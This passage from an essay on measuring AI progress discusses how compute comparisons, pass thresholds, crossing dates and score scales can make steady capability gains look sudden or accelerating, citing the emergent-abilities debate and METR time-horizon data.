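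Estimates of progress can vary widely depending on which models are compared. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in July 2025, with training compute of perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 that December with about 4.2 × 10²⁴, an apparent 119-fold reduction in five months. But the open model Qwen3-235B had already scored 145.8 in July with about 4.8 × 10²⁴, and DeepSeek-V3.2 used only about an eighth less compute than that. The three scores are too uncertain to rank the models. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, it would fall about twofold in five months.

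### What the dates leave out

Crossing dates put events in order but don't measure the distance between abilities. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the video game Slay the Spire at the easiest difficulty and 17% at the hardest. A 50% threshold at the easiest difficulty would have recorded a crossing without showing how much harder the hardest difficulty was.

A delay in months doesn't measure that distance either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on METR's time horizon. Closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so Mozilla calculates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If closed models' horizons began doubling every three months, the same 4.4-month delay would mean they could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

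A pass mark can also make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 98% it completes 82%. The model crosses a 50% line when its success rate per step reaches about 93.3%, even though its ability is improving no faster at that point than before.

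Longer tasks make the effect stronger. With 100 steps, raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99.5% lifts the completion rate from 13% to 61%. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, and some steps are much harder than others, so these figures only illustrate the pattern. Testers can get earlier warning by recording partial progress. On the institute's 32-step attack, for example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which a count of completed attacks would not show.

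Researchers disagreed about this effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed many of these jumps to the scoring. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual.

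Wei answered that people often care about the strict measure, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, not a nearly correct answer. An attacker likewise gains more from a finished attack than from a nearly finished one. Later work also found jumps that partial credit did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reported tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous measures.

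A model's ability may improve smoothly while its usefulness jumps, and a threshold frozen at the useful level correctly dates the jump. It is a mistake to infer from that date that the model itself changed abruptly, or to assume from a smooth curve drawn afterwards that the crossing was predictable. To predict it, people would have needed to know beforehand which partial score to track and what value of it the whole task required.

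Measuring the size of an improvement is harder still, because capability has no natural scale, and scores alone can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 70% in one year and to 85% in the next. The yearly gain shrank from 20 points to 15, but the failure rate fell by 40% in the first year (from 50% to 30%) and by 50% in the second (from 30% to 15%). Progress slowed by the first measure and sped up by the second.

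Even when many tests are combined into one scale, whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the units. Ho and colleagues found that leading models' capability rose in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale. They also found that equal steps on that scale corresponded to equal multiples of METR's time horizon, so a year of progress multiplied the horizon by about 7.6. The two measures give fairly similar rankings of models, but a graph of capability shows steady progress, while a graph of the time horizon in hours curves sharply upwards.

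The units of the capability scale depend partly on Ho and colleagues' choice of the logistic curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Apparent progress also depends on which tests people write, and they tend to write tests that current models fail but the next few might pass. If they started writing tests with a narrower range of difficulty, models would saturate them faster, and the count of saturated tests would accelerate even if ability grew as before.

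Stretching the scale doesn't change the crossing dates, as long as the models stay in the same order. Those dates are most useful when someone cares about the threshold itself. Another commenter on *How far behind are open models* suggests that an open model at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from September 2025, is already good enough for an experienced programmer who wants to keep checking the code. For that programmer, the date when an open model reaches Sonnet 4.5's level matters more than how far the best closed models have advanced since.
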